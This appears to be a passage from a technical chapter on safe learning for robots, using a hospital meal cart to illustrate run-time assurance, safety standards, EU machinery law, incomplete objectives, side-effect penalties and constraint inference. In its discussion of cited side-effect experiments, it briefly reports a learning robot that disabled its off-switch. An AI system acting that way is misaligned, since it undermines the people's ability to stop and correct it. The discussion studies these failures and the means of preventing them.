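All of these statistical methods assume that future conditions resemble the tested ones. Suppose the cart never fails on dry floors and fails in 1% of runs on wet ones. If 1% of test runs are on wet floors, the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If 30% of runs are on wet floors in winter, the rate rises to 30 in 10,000. The test result no longer applies, even though the policy has not changed and the test was done correctly.

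The engineer could have caught this by recording floor conditions and reporting the two rates separately, but that only works for differences that somebody thought to record. People may also change their behaviour in response to the robot. For example, staff who learn that the cart always stops may begin to step out in front of it.

It is hard even to tell when a situation is new to a model trained on internet data. Sinha and colleagues ask what it would mean for something to lie outside the distribution of the internet. They recommend evaluating models continuously, as is already usual for self-driving cars, rather than only once before release. A hospital could do this by counting the cart's near misses every week and withdrawing it if they rise.

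### Run-time assurance

Engineers can avoid verifying the learned policy by using *run-time assurance*. The learned policy controls the robot while a monitor checks the state, and a simple, verified backup controller takes over when the monitor detects that it might soon be too late to do so safely. The model predictive shielding described earlier is one version. The proof has to cover only the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, all of which can be short pieces of ordinary code.

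The switch has to allow for the worst command the policy could give before the next check. Suppose the accelerating cart moves at 1.5 m/s, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the policy could accelerate by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case, the cart covers 0.155 metres before the next check and reaches 1.6 m/s, then needs another 1.28 metres to stop. The monitor must hand over when the gap falls below 1.435 metres, which is about 0.31 metres more than the cart would need if it braked at once. This threshold works for any policy, including one with random weights.

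The arrangement works well when the robot has a simple safe action and a reliable sensor. The cart has both if a laser scanner measures the gap. The arrangement works less well if only another neural network can detect a person, since the safety of the whole system then depends on a component that nobody has verified. A humanoid also has no obvious backup action, because cutting the power stops a cart but makes a balancing robot fall, possibly onto a person nearby.

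### Standards for robots

Safety standards are documents in which committees of engineers set out what a type of machine should do. Following them is usually voluntary, but manufacturers rely on them to show that they comply with the law.

For industrial arms the main standard is ISO 10218. A revision of its first part, listed as ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2024), reached the publication stage in December 2024 and appeared in 2025. The second part covers complete installations, and its new edition took in the rules for collaborative work that ISO had issued separately in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066. These rules contain constraints of the kind that this field trains on. Under one of them, the robot must stay far enough from a person to stop before contact. If the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15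 metres to stop, the distance is

$$1.6\times0.4+1\times0.1+0.15=0.89\ \text{metres},$$

plus allowances for sensor error. Another rule permits contact but limits its force and pressure for each part of the body.

ISO 13482, which dates from 2014, applies to robots outside factories. The draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), covers service robots in private and commercial settings, but not industrial or medical ones. It would probably cover a meal cart.

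Robots that balance actively have no published standard of their own. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. It covers ground robots with any number of legs or wheels in industrial environments. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel European version that excludes, among other things, work with molten metal and acids. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised a September guide that examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published, though the revised ISO 13482 was awaiting final approval. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and had already found that standards lagged behind the technology.

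### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies directly in every member state and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers must assess the risks of a machine, reduce them, and document how they did so. Several of its requirements bear directly on learned behaviour:

- A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
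- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this includes any learning phase.
- Software-based safety systems in such machines must be able to record data on their safety decisions, and the records must remain available for a year.
- Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, let a remote supervisor stop them, start them or move them to a safe position. They must not run while this function is off, and must still perform their safety functions by themselves.
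- If sensor data controls safety-related operations, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it.

The second requirement allows a robot to keep learning while it works, provided that learning cannot loosen its safety limits. A cart could learn faster routes, but it could not learn to shorten its stopping margin if that might endanger somebody.

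The requirements for control systems and moving parts contain no numerical failure rate, so a manufacturer cannot use them to determine whether 1 collision in 10,000 deliveries is acceptable, or whether 30,000 clean runs would prove that rate. The manufacturer has to make those judgements using the risk assessment and the standards.

#### Who has to check

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but the strictest category requires a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. This category includes safety components and systems built into machines that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The manufacturer can have the notified body examine the type of machine, approve the company's quality system or check each unit.

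The category covers a learned component only if it ensures a safety function. The cart is in this category if it depends on a learning network to recognise people, but not merely because a neural network steers it while a conventional scanner and a verified controller stop it. Run-time assurance can therefore make both the proof and the approval easier. Conventional person detectors and safety logic units belong to a less strict category. Manufacturers can certify these products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards (European standards written at the Commission's request to support a law) that cover all the relevant requirements, as the Machinery Expert Group (2026) noted in draft minutes from April. At that point the Commission had not yet published its first list of such standards under the new regulation.

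#### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and most networks stop changing when training ends. The recitals exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and carries out only programmed functions. On a narrow reading, a network with fixed weights is incapable of evolving and needs no notified body. Intertek (2025), which sells testing and certification, favours a broader reading, in which a system that learned before deployment can still count as self-evolving.

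The wording favours the narrow reading, since a fixed network does not evolve in any ordinary sense, but the stated purpose favours the broad one. The recitals justify outside assessment on the grounds that such systems depend on data and are opaque, and a frozen network is just as opaque as one that is still learning. The official guide has not settled the question and will not be binding in any case. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group endorsed the official guide's first four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Until a court or the Commission decides, a manufacturer whose robot relies on a frozen network to detect people would be prudent to plan for assessment by a notified body.

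#### Updates and later rules

Any change to a network's weights invalidates a proof about that network, but the regulation does not require a new assessment for every change. A machine already in use needs one only after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength. A hospital could therefore load new weights that invalidate every earlier test without triggering a new legal assessment. The original risk assessment should cover updates that the manufacturer does plan.

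In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act so that the Act's high-risk requirements will not apply directly to machinery. According to the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, this in principle spares manufacturers a separate assessment under the Act. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk and that are either safety components or machines themselves. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until these more detailed requirements apply, robots that reach the market from January 2027 will have to meet the general rules above, in many cases without a harmonised standard that shows how.

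## What goes wrong when constraints are missing from the list

Verification covers only the constraints in the specification, and the same is true of training, filtering and safe exploration. Step by step, the argument that this leads to harm runs as follows:

1. Constrained methods enforce only the constraints that somebody has written down.
2. Nobody can write down everything that matters.
3. Optimisation tends to push the quantities that nobody mentioned to extremes.
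4. So a robot can satisfy every stated constraint and still do harm.

If the list is incomplete and the robot enforces nothing else, harm is already possible. The claim about optimisation is what makes it likely.

### A cart carrying soup

Suppose the hospital cart has to carry soup down a 24-metre corridor. It earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one point per second on the way. Its only constraint is to keep clear of people. The soup spills at any speed above 1.2 m/s, but nobody has written that down. Ignoring the time spent speeding up and slowing down, the cart's options include:

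| Speed | Time | Points | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 30 s | 70 | Safe |
| 1.2 m/s | 20 s | 80 | Safe |
| 1.25 m/s | 19.2 s | 80.8 | Spilled |
| 2 m/s | 12 s | 88 | Spilled |

Training therefore produces a cart that drives at 2 m/s and spills soup on every delivery. The cart never touches anyone, so a safety filter would not slow it down in an empty corridor, and a verifier could prove that it meets its specification.

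The cart can learn to spill even for a small gain. If its top speed were 1.25 m/s, it would still learn to choose that speed over 1.2 m/s, for less than one extra point. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes this as implicit indifference. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment places no value on the rest, so the robot may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage.

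After the first spill, the engineer can add a speed limit of 1.2 m/s. The cart then makes up time by braking at 1 m/s² instead of a gentle 0.3 m/s². This saves 1.4 seconds at the end of the corridor, but the soup slops over the front of the bowl. A limit on braking would fix that, but the soup could still spill when the cart turns at a bend.

### When an incomplete objective is bound to do harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective always ends badly. The paper describes the world by $L$ attributes a person cares about, such as prompt meals and clean floors. The person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, which the paper expresses as a constraint $C(s)\le0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The robot's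 objective includes only some of the attributes, and the robot improves that objective step by step, as far as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it a little more and use the freed resources to raise one that is mentioned. They note that the lowest possible value may be harmless.

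The second result gives conditions under which optimising the incomplete objective eventually lowers the person's utility to any given level, however low. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of states with $C(s)\le0$ and $U(s)\ge u$ must be compact for every $u$), and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the first condition to hold, because the tenth improvement in speed is then worth less than the first, while the tenth loss of soup does more harm.

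A small example satisfies these conditions. Let $x$ be promptness and $y$ steadiness, with $x+y\le0$ and

$$U=-e^{-x}-e^{-y}.$$

The objective mentions only promptness, and the cart starts out slow and steady:

| Promptness $x$ | Steadiness $y$ | Utility $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 2 | −2 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |

Speeding up raises utility at first, which could easily persuade the hospital that the objective is good. Utility then falls without limit. If steadiness could not drop below −1, because a bowl can only be emptied once, utility would stop falling at −3.1, no worse than at the start.

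The theorem makes the strong assumption that every attribute competes with every other for resources, but a real cart gains nothing by changing the colour of the walls. The danger is therefore greatest for things that conflict with the task, such as full bowls and people's patience. The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the robot never stops optimising, which is impossible for a cart limited to 2 m/s.

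An objective can also include a quantity but give it the wrong weight. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for an intermediate step makes it optimal to stay at that step forever, because moving on to the goal would mean a long wait before any further reward. Similarly, a cart that received a small reward for every second at the serving hatch might never leave it.

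### Can anyone write a complete list?

A robot sometimes stays within an unlisted limit only because a listed one happens to enforce it. If the hospital caps the cart at 1 m/s to protect patients, the cap also helps keep the soup from spilling. But the soup loses this protection as soon as somebody finds a better way to protect patients and raises the cap.

Sinha and colleagues argue that nobody can write a complete list of constraints for general-purpose robots. Traditional robot safety concerns physical states to avoid, such as collisions, which engineers can describe with geometry. A robot in a home also needs common-sense limits. It should not serve peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy, hand a one-year-old an uncut blueberry or leave a blanket on a space heater. These limits depend on what things are and how people use them, which cannot be determined from positions and speeds.

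The limits also depend on circumstances. Switching off a building's electricity is fine during scheduled maintenance and dangerous at other times. Some limits are unspoken. Someone who tells a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia. Harm may also follow long after the mistake, as when the blanket takes an hour to catch fire. Sinha and colleagues conclude that listing this "long tail" of constraints is infeasible, and that even defining a state that could express them all is extremely hard.

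They argue from examples and do not estimate how long the list would be, but a simple count supports their argument. A home with 200 kinds of object has 19,900 possible pairs, such as a blanket and a heater, and 1.3 million possible groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but someone would have to think of the harmful ones to include them in the list.

General rules can shorten the list by covering many cases at once, but they rely more on the robot's judgement. "Keep flammable things off hot surfaces" covers the blanket, the plastic bag and the newspaper. To apply it, the robot must recognise what is flammable and what is hot, and allow for exceptions such as cooking oil, which is flammable but belongs in a hot pan.

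Many robots are not general-purpose, which weakens the claim that no list of constraints can be complete. If a cart carries only sealed trays along one corridor, engineers can observe nearly everything it affects, and a few weeks of trials will probably reveal most of the constraints they forgot. The claim is strongest for robots that take open-ended instructions. Rachman and colleagues open their essay with a request for a bath, "nice and toasty". The person asking gives no maximum temperature and wouldn't expect to have to.

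### Modest objectives and familiar routes

Another objection is that optimisation causes trouble only when it is intense. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews several works that propose limiting how hard a system optimises. The hospital could replace "as fast as possible" with "within 30 seconds". Every speed from 0.8 to 2 m/s would then earn the same reward, so the reward would no longer favour 2 m/s.

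However, nothing keeps the cart below 1.2 m/s. If training settles on a speed in that range at random, the soup spills two times out of three. A modest objective removes the pressure to do harm, but it still doesn't penalise spills. The objective also has to be modest enough, because with a deadline of 15 seconds the cart needs at least 1.6 m/s and the soup spills on every delivery that arrives on time.

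Copying familiar behaviour gives better protection against missing constraints. A cart that copies the route and pace of staff who have carried soup for years also stays within limits that nobody stated. Amodei and colleagues similarly argue that the present state of a room may reflect what people want, so random disturbances are more likely to make it worse than better.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a formal counterpart to this. If the robot keeps every attribute that its objective leaves out at its starting value, and the objective values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in the objective is an equal gain for the person. But it is hard to know what to hold constant. Keeping the cart at the pace staff adopted for sandwiches makes its behaviour familiar, but doesn't stop soup from spilling. A robot confined to what people already do also cannot find a better way to do the job,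 and people often buy a robot for that purpose.

Optimisation therefore pushes unlisted quantities to extremes only when they limit progress towards the objective and the robot is free enough to exploit them. Many of the robots now being developed meet both conditions, so developers have good reason not to rely on a written list alone.

### Penalties on side effects

If engineers cannot list every harmful change, they can discourage change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

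$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is the *baseline* state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both the baseline and the measure are easy to get wrong.

#### Measuring the change

*Relative reachability* measures how many options the robot has closed off:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big).$$

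In the simplest version, $R(s;y)$ is 1 if the robot can get from state $s$ to state $y$ and 0 if it cannot. A room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight possible arrangements. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking all three leaves one, for a penalty of 0.875. An older measure, based only on whether the robot could still return to the baseline, gave the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

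*Attainable utility* instead measures how much the robot has changed its ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the robot a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which can be random, and subtract

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward of type $i$ that the robot could still collect after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose the cart could collect 10 points on each of five auxiliary goals, and jamming a lift would cut each to 6. The fraction is $20/50=0.4$. With $\lambda=0.67$, jamming the lift costs about 0.27. If the delivery earns a reward of 1, the cart avoids jamming the lift when it has an equally quick alternative, but jams it when there is no other way to deliver.

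Random goals work because many goals depend on the same things. A broken lift, for example, makes nearly any task in a hospital harder. In Turner and colleagues' simulated rooms, five random reward functions were enough. The measure also penalises gains in ability, so the robot has a reason not to disable its off-switch.

#### Choosing what to compare with

A side-effect penalty that compares the current state with the starting state penalises changes the robot did not cause, and so rewards the robot for preventing them. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where the robot takes a dish off the belt to stop a customer eating it. If the penalty instead compares the current state with a world in which the robot had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because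 the vase breaks in that world.

*Stepwise inaction* compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline avoided both problems in their tests when combined with relative reachability or attainable utility. In Turner and colleagues' five test rooms, a robot with their penalty avoided every side effect, while one with no penalty caused a side effect in three. But the robot with the penalty planned with a perfect model of its surroundings, and a version that learned without a model still disabled its off-switch.

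Doing nothing is also a poor standard for a robot in the middle of a task. If a robot is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the penalty would then not discourage the robot from spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the robot for staying able to do possible later tasks, excluding any that would have become impossible by default. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the outcomes of actions are deterministic.

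#### What the penalties miss

All these experiments used small grids of squares. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and the 10,000-point grid of the cart's gap and speed already has 100 million pairs. Attainable utility should scale better, since it needs only one learned function per auxiliary goal.

The penalties also depend on what the state includes. If the cart's state consists only of its speed and its gap to a person, spilling soup adds nothing to the penalty. Adding the soup to the state solves that problem, but someone has to anticipate the spill. The penalties also measure change, which is only a rough guide to harm, since the cart may frighten a patient without disturbing any object in the room.

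### Locking everything until a person frees it

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a room by its features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is closed. The robot knows that some features are *free* to change and that others are *locked*. It treats the remaining *unknown* features as locked until a person says otherwise, so it does not take a lack of instructions as permission to change them.

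This turns the problem back into constrained optimisation. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The robot solves

$$\max_x\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x(s,a)=0$$

for every state $s$ in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value, with further constraints that make $x$ consistent with the dynamics. It then works out which questions could improve the result.

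#### Three unknown features

Suppose the cart has to cross a day room and does not know whether it may dirty the rug, move a folding screen or open the balcony door. It has four routes:

- over the rug, which takes 10 seconds;
- past the screen, which takes 14 seconds and means moving it;
- around the edge, which takes 30 seconds and changes nothing;
- across the balcony, which takes 40 seconds and means opening the door.

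If the cart doesn't ask for any permissions, it goes around the edge. Asking about the balcony door wouldn't help, because that route would be slower than the edge even with permission. The rug and the screen are *relevant*, meaning that the best route would change them under some set of permissions.

If the cart may ask about only one feature, Zhang and colleagues choose the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, the most time the cart could lose by not having asked a different question. The table gives the crossing time after each question:

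| What the cart may change | Asks about rug | Asks about screen | Asks about door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug only | 10 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Screen only | 30 s | 14 s | 30 s |
| Rug and screen | 10 s | 14 s | 30 s |
| Neither | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| **Maximum regret** | **16 s** | **20 s** | **20 s** |

The cart should ask about the rug. If the answer is yes, it does not need to ask about the screen. If the answer is no and it may ask again, the only useful question is about the screen.

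#### When no route is permitted yet

The cart may start with no permitted route. It could stay where it is without changing anything, but then it would not deliver any soup. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) look for the order of questions that leads most quickly to a permitted route or a proof that none exists.

Their example fits a second room, where every route goes through a closed door and then either over a rug or past a screen. The cart thinks there is a 50% chance that it may open the door, and a 60% chance each for the rug and the screen. A plausible strategy is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the feature most likely to be free, which here means the rug or the screen. This takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first takes

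$$1+0.5\times(1+0.4)=1.7,$$

because a refusal settles the matter at once. The best question is the one whose answer rules out or completes the most routes, which is not always the one most likely to get a yes.

The calculation becomes slow as the number of features grows. In the worst case, finding the relevant features means solving a planning problem for every subset of them, which is about a thousand problems for 10 features and a trillion for 40. In simulated rooms with 14 carpets, computing the best question took about 41 seconds. Zhang and colleagues' faster approximations needed nearly as few questions.

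#### What the method takes for granted

Locking every feature by default is an improvement, because a forgotten feature then wastes time instead of causing harm. But somebody still has to list the features. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has this list, that people understand it, and that the robot knows which actions change which features. A cart whose list leaves out soup will never ask about it. In the opening example of *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), a robot pushes a box over a rug without knowing that this dirties the rug. One remedy the paper describes is to change the surroundings, which here could mean rolling up the rug first.

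The list of features is still likely to be much shorter than the list of everything that could go wrong with them. The remaining weakness is that a single answer may not cover every situation. For example, a person who tells the robot "You may cross the rug" is probably assuming that its wheels are clean.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this to infer what the engineer wanted. They assume that the engineer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour in the situations used for design:

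$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)]\big).$$

Here $\tilde w$ holds the weights in the written reward, $w^*$ holds the weights the engineer wanted, and $\tilde M$ is the design environment. The vector $\phi(\xi)$ counts what happens along a path $\xi$, such as metres of grass crossed, and $\beta$ represents how competent the engineer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each $w^*$ given $\tilde w$.

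Suppose the engineer designed the cart's reward when it carried only sandwiches. The true penalty for a spill might be 0, 20 or 50 points. Nothing could spill during design, so the written reward fits all three values equally well, and the cart should remain unsure which is right. When it first carries soup, driving at 2 m/s earns 88, 68 or 38 points depending on the true penalty, while driving at 1.2 m/s earns 80 in every case. A cart that plans for the worst case therefore drives at 1.2 m/s, even though nobody mentioned spilling.

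Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot whose designer had planned for grass and dirt but not lava. A robot that optimised the reward as written drove through the lava. Their robot went round it, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor features.

Krakovna and colleagues object that the method assumes the written reward was correct in the design environment. If the engineer had tested the cart with soup and failed to notice the spills, the cart would infer from the reward that spilling is acceptable. Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid harmless novelties, such as a new colour of floor. Exact inference is impractical for large problems, because it means working out how the robot would behave under every reward the engineer could have written.

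### Stopping or asking when unsure

A simpler policy is to call a person whenever the robot is uncertain. This works only if the robot's uncertainty is a good guide to danger. The soup cart is not uncertain, because its state, reward and constraints don't include soup. Sinha and colleagues also point out that a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk, so it has no reason to be uncertain about serving it.

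Uncertainty is hard to measure in large models. A standard technique is to train several models and see where their outputs differ, but Sinha and colleagues consider this computationally infeasible for models of this size. Even a good measure would probably miss some dangerous situations.

Frequent questions also use up people's time. Suppose a hospital's 50 carts each make 40 deliveries a day, and each question takes a nurse 30 seconds to answer. One question per 20 deliveries would take 50 minutes of staff time a day, but three questions per delivery would take 50 hours. Staff who get that many questions may well start answering yes without looking.

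Stopping can also be risky. Amodei and colleagues note that suddenly ceasing to act is "anything but passive" for a robot carrying a heavy box.

Asking people for corrections works better as a regular practice than as an emergency measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can keep improving the outcome by repeatedly giving the robot a new objective that covers whatever matters most at the time, provided the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If the robot also holds everything outside its objective constant between corrections, and each new objective pairs what currently matters most with what matters least, the process converges on the best possible outcome. Turner and colleagues add that correction is useless once the robot has broken something irreplaceable.

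### The cost of caution

Each of these methods, taken to its limit, produces a robot that does nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for a person who must guard against the worst possible robot. Such a robot could ruin an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. In Turner and colleagues' tests, a robot with a penalty weight above 1 never reached its goal. A cart changes its position, drains its battery and wears the floor whenever it moves, so it could not move at all if every feature were locked.

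Doing nothing can also cause harm, since a patient who needs lunch is worse off if the cart stops than if it moves slowly. With a penalty, the robot can still act if the reward is large enough. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, which an absolute ban on irreversible changes would forbid but a penalty would allow. However, a penalty would also let the robot break a vase if the reward for hurrying were high enough. Locks can be too restrictive, because they stop the robot from breaking either the eggs or the vase until somebody gives permission.

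The best choice depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. In the day room, the cautious route adds 20 seconds to each of the cart's crossings, or 13 minutes a day over 40 crossings. A nurse could answer a question about the rug in 30 seconds, and a yes would save the cart that time. Asking is worthwhile for something that someone can clean, like the rug. If a mistake could injure a person, the cart should stay on the slow route until it has an answer.

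For a robot with a few dozen features, the most dependable of these answers is therefore to lock every feature and ask about the relevant ones, because the resulting mistakes are usually delays. A household robot has too many features for anyone to go through, so most of its permissions must come from other sources, such as how people already behave or a model trained on text and images.

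## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

The way people do a job is evidence of limits that nobody wrote down. In the day room, crossing the rug takes 10 seconds and going around the edge takes 30. If nurses in a hurry always push the meal cart around the edge, there is probably a reason not to cross the rug. *Constraint inference* starts with what a demonstrator was trying to achieve and infers limits that would explain why they passed up an easier or more rewarding course.

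*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but a lion is sitting on it. The simulator includes the goal but not the lion, so a robot trained there learns to take the lower bridge. A robot that sees an expert take the longer route can conclude that something is wrong with the lower bridge, without knowing what.

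A robot that infers the constraint an expert was following can use it when planning routes to other destinations, whereas a robot that only imitates the expert learns just the demonstrated route.

### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They start from a *nominal* model, which contains the dynamics and a simple reward, such as minus the travel time, but none of the unknown constraints. They also assume that the demonstrator usually, but not always, picks good paths. If $C$ is the set of things that are off limits, a path $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ that respects $C$ has probability

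$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\text{permitted }\xi'}e^{R(\xi')},$$

and a path that breaks $C$ has probability zero. For $N$ independent demonstrations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ that all respect $C$,

$$P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{R(\xi_i)} .$$

Only $Z(C)$ depends on the constraint, so the most likely constraint is the one that makes $Z(C)$ smallest while allowing every path the demonstrator took. This constraint excludes the largest share, by probability, of the paths expected without it.

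Suppose four equally quick corridors lead to a ward, and in ten deliveries the staff use only two of them. If all four corridors are permitted, the probability of that exact sequence of choices is $(1/4)^{10}$. If the two unused corridors are forbidden, the probability is $(1/2)^{10}$, which is $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as high.

The odds of a ban also depend on how common such bans are, so they are not necessarily 1,024 to 1. Scobee and Sastry treat all constraints as equally likely beforehand, but if only about one such pair of corridors in a thousand is off limits, a ban is about as likely as not after the ten deliveries.

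#### Why the search needs a stopping rule

Checking every combination of constraints would take too long, so Scobee and Sastry add one at a time. In each round, they look at the states, actions and other features that appear in no demonstration, and forbid the one that the largest share of expected paths would involve. After two rounds, this greedy search has removed at least 75% of the probability that the best pair of constraints could remove. With more rounds the guarantee falls, but never below about 63%.

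Forbidding something that nobody did cannot make the demonstrations less likely, so without a stopping rule the search would forbid everything the demonstrators happened not to do. Scobee and Sastry stop the search when a new constraint reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated and the predicted paths by less than a threshold. If the staff split their deliveries evenly between two corridors, the first ban reduces the divergence by $\ln(4/3)\approx0.29$ and the second by $\ln(3/2)\approx0.41$. Both reductions exceed 0.1, a threshold that worked well in their tests, so the search would keep both bans.

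However, these reductions do not depend on the number of deliveries. Two deliveries, one along each of two corridors, give the same figures as a thousand, even though two deliveries always leave at least two of the four corridors unused. The rule limits how closely the constraints fit the data but does not account for how much data there is. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated tests, false constraints were more common when there were few demonstrations.

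They also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into squares one foot wide, and learned the nominal reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The method detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were clear.

### Continuous states

A list of forbidden squares works on a grid, but a robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, which outputs a number near 1 if action $a$ seems permitted in state $s$ and near 0 if it does not. Training alternates between two steps. First, Lagrangian training finds a policy that earns a high reward under the current constraint. Then the network's weights move in the direction

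$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where the $\tau_i$ are demonstrations, the $\hat\tau_j$ are the policy's own attempts, and $\zeta_\theta$ of a whole path is the product over its steps. The update raises $\zeta$ where the demonstrators go and lowers it where the policy goes. If both go there equally often, the two effects cancel, so the network learns to forbid the tempting places that only the policy visits. An extra term pulls $\zeta$ towards 1 to discourage needless bans.

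In one test, the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Ant could move backwards more easily than forwards, but a hidden rule forbade going more than 3 units behind the start. Robots trained with the inferred constraint earned as much reward as the expert that knew the rule.

### Inferring limits from optimality

Another family of methods uses the mathematics of constrained optimisation. Suppose staff carry soup at 1.2 m/s, and an engineer knows they are trying to minimise $(v-2)^2$, where $v$ is their speed in m/s. Going slightly faster would reduce this value, so if the staff chose the best speed available to them, some limit must prevent them from going faster.

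The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which an optimal solution normally has to satisfy, make this precise. For a limit $v\le v_{\max}$ with multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, they require

$$2(v-2)+\lambda=0,\qquad \lambda\,(v-v_{\max})=0 .$$

At $v=1.2$, the first condition gives $\lambda=1.6$. Since $\lambda$ is not zero, the second gives $v_{\max}=1.2$, so one demonstration is enough to recover the speed limit for soup. If the staff carry sandwiches at 2 m/s, then $\lambda=0$, and the engineer learns only that any limit is at least 2 m/s.

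Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, show when such methods can recover a limit exactly. For a linear limit on a state of $n$ numbers, the engineer must identify $n$ linearly independent states in which the demonstrator was at the limit. For a straight wall in a plane, two points of contact are enough. When nobody knows which states touch a limit, their algorithm searches for limits and multipliers that come as close as possible to satisfying the KKT conditions, adding limits one by one until the improvement becomes small.

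The weakness is the assumption that the demonstrator behaves optimally. If the staff walk at 1.2 m/s because they are tired, the same calculation produces a speed limit that does not exist.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

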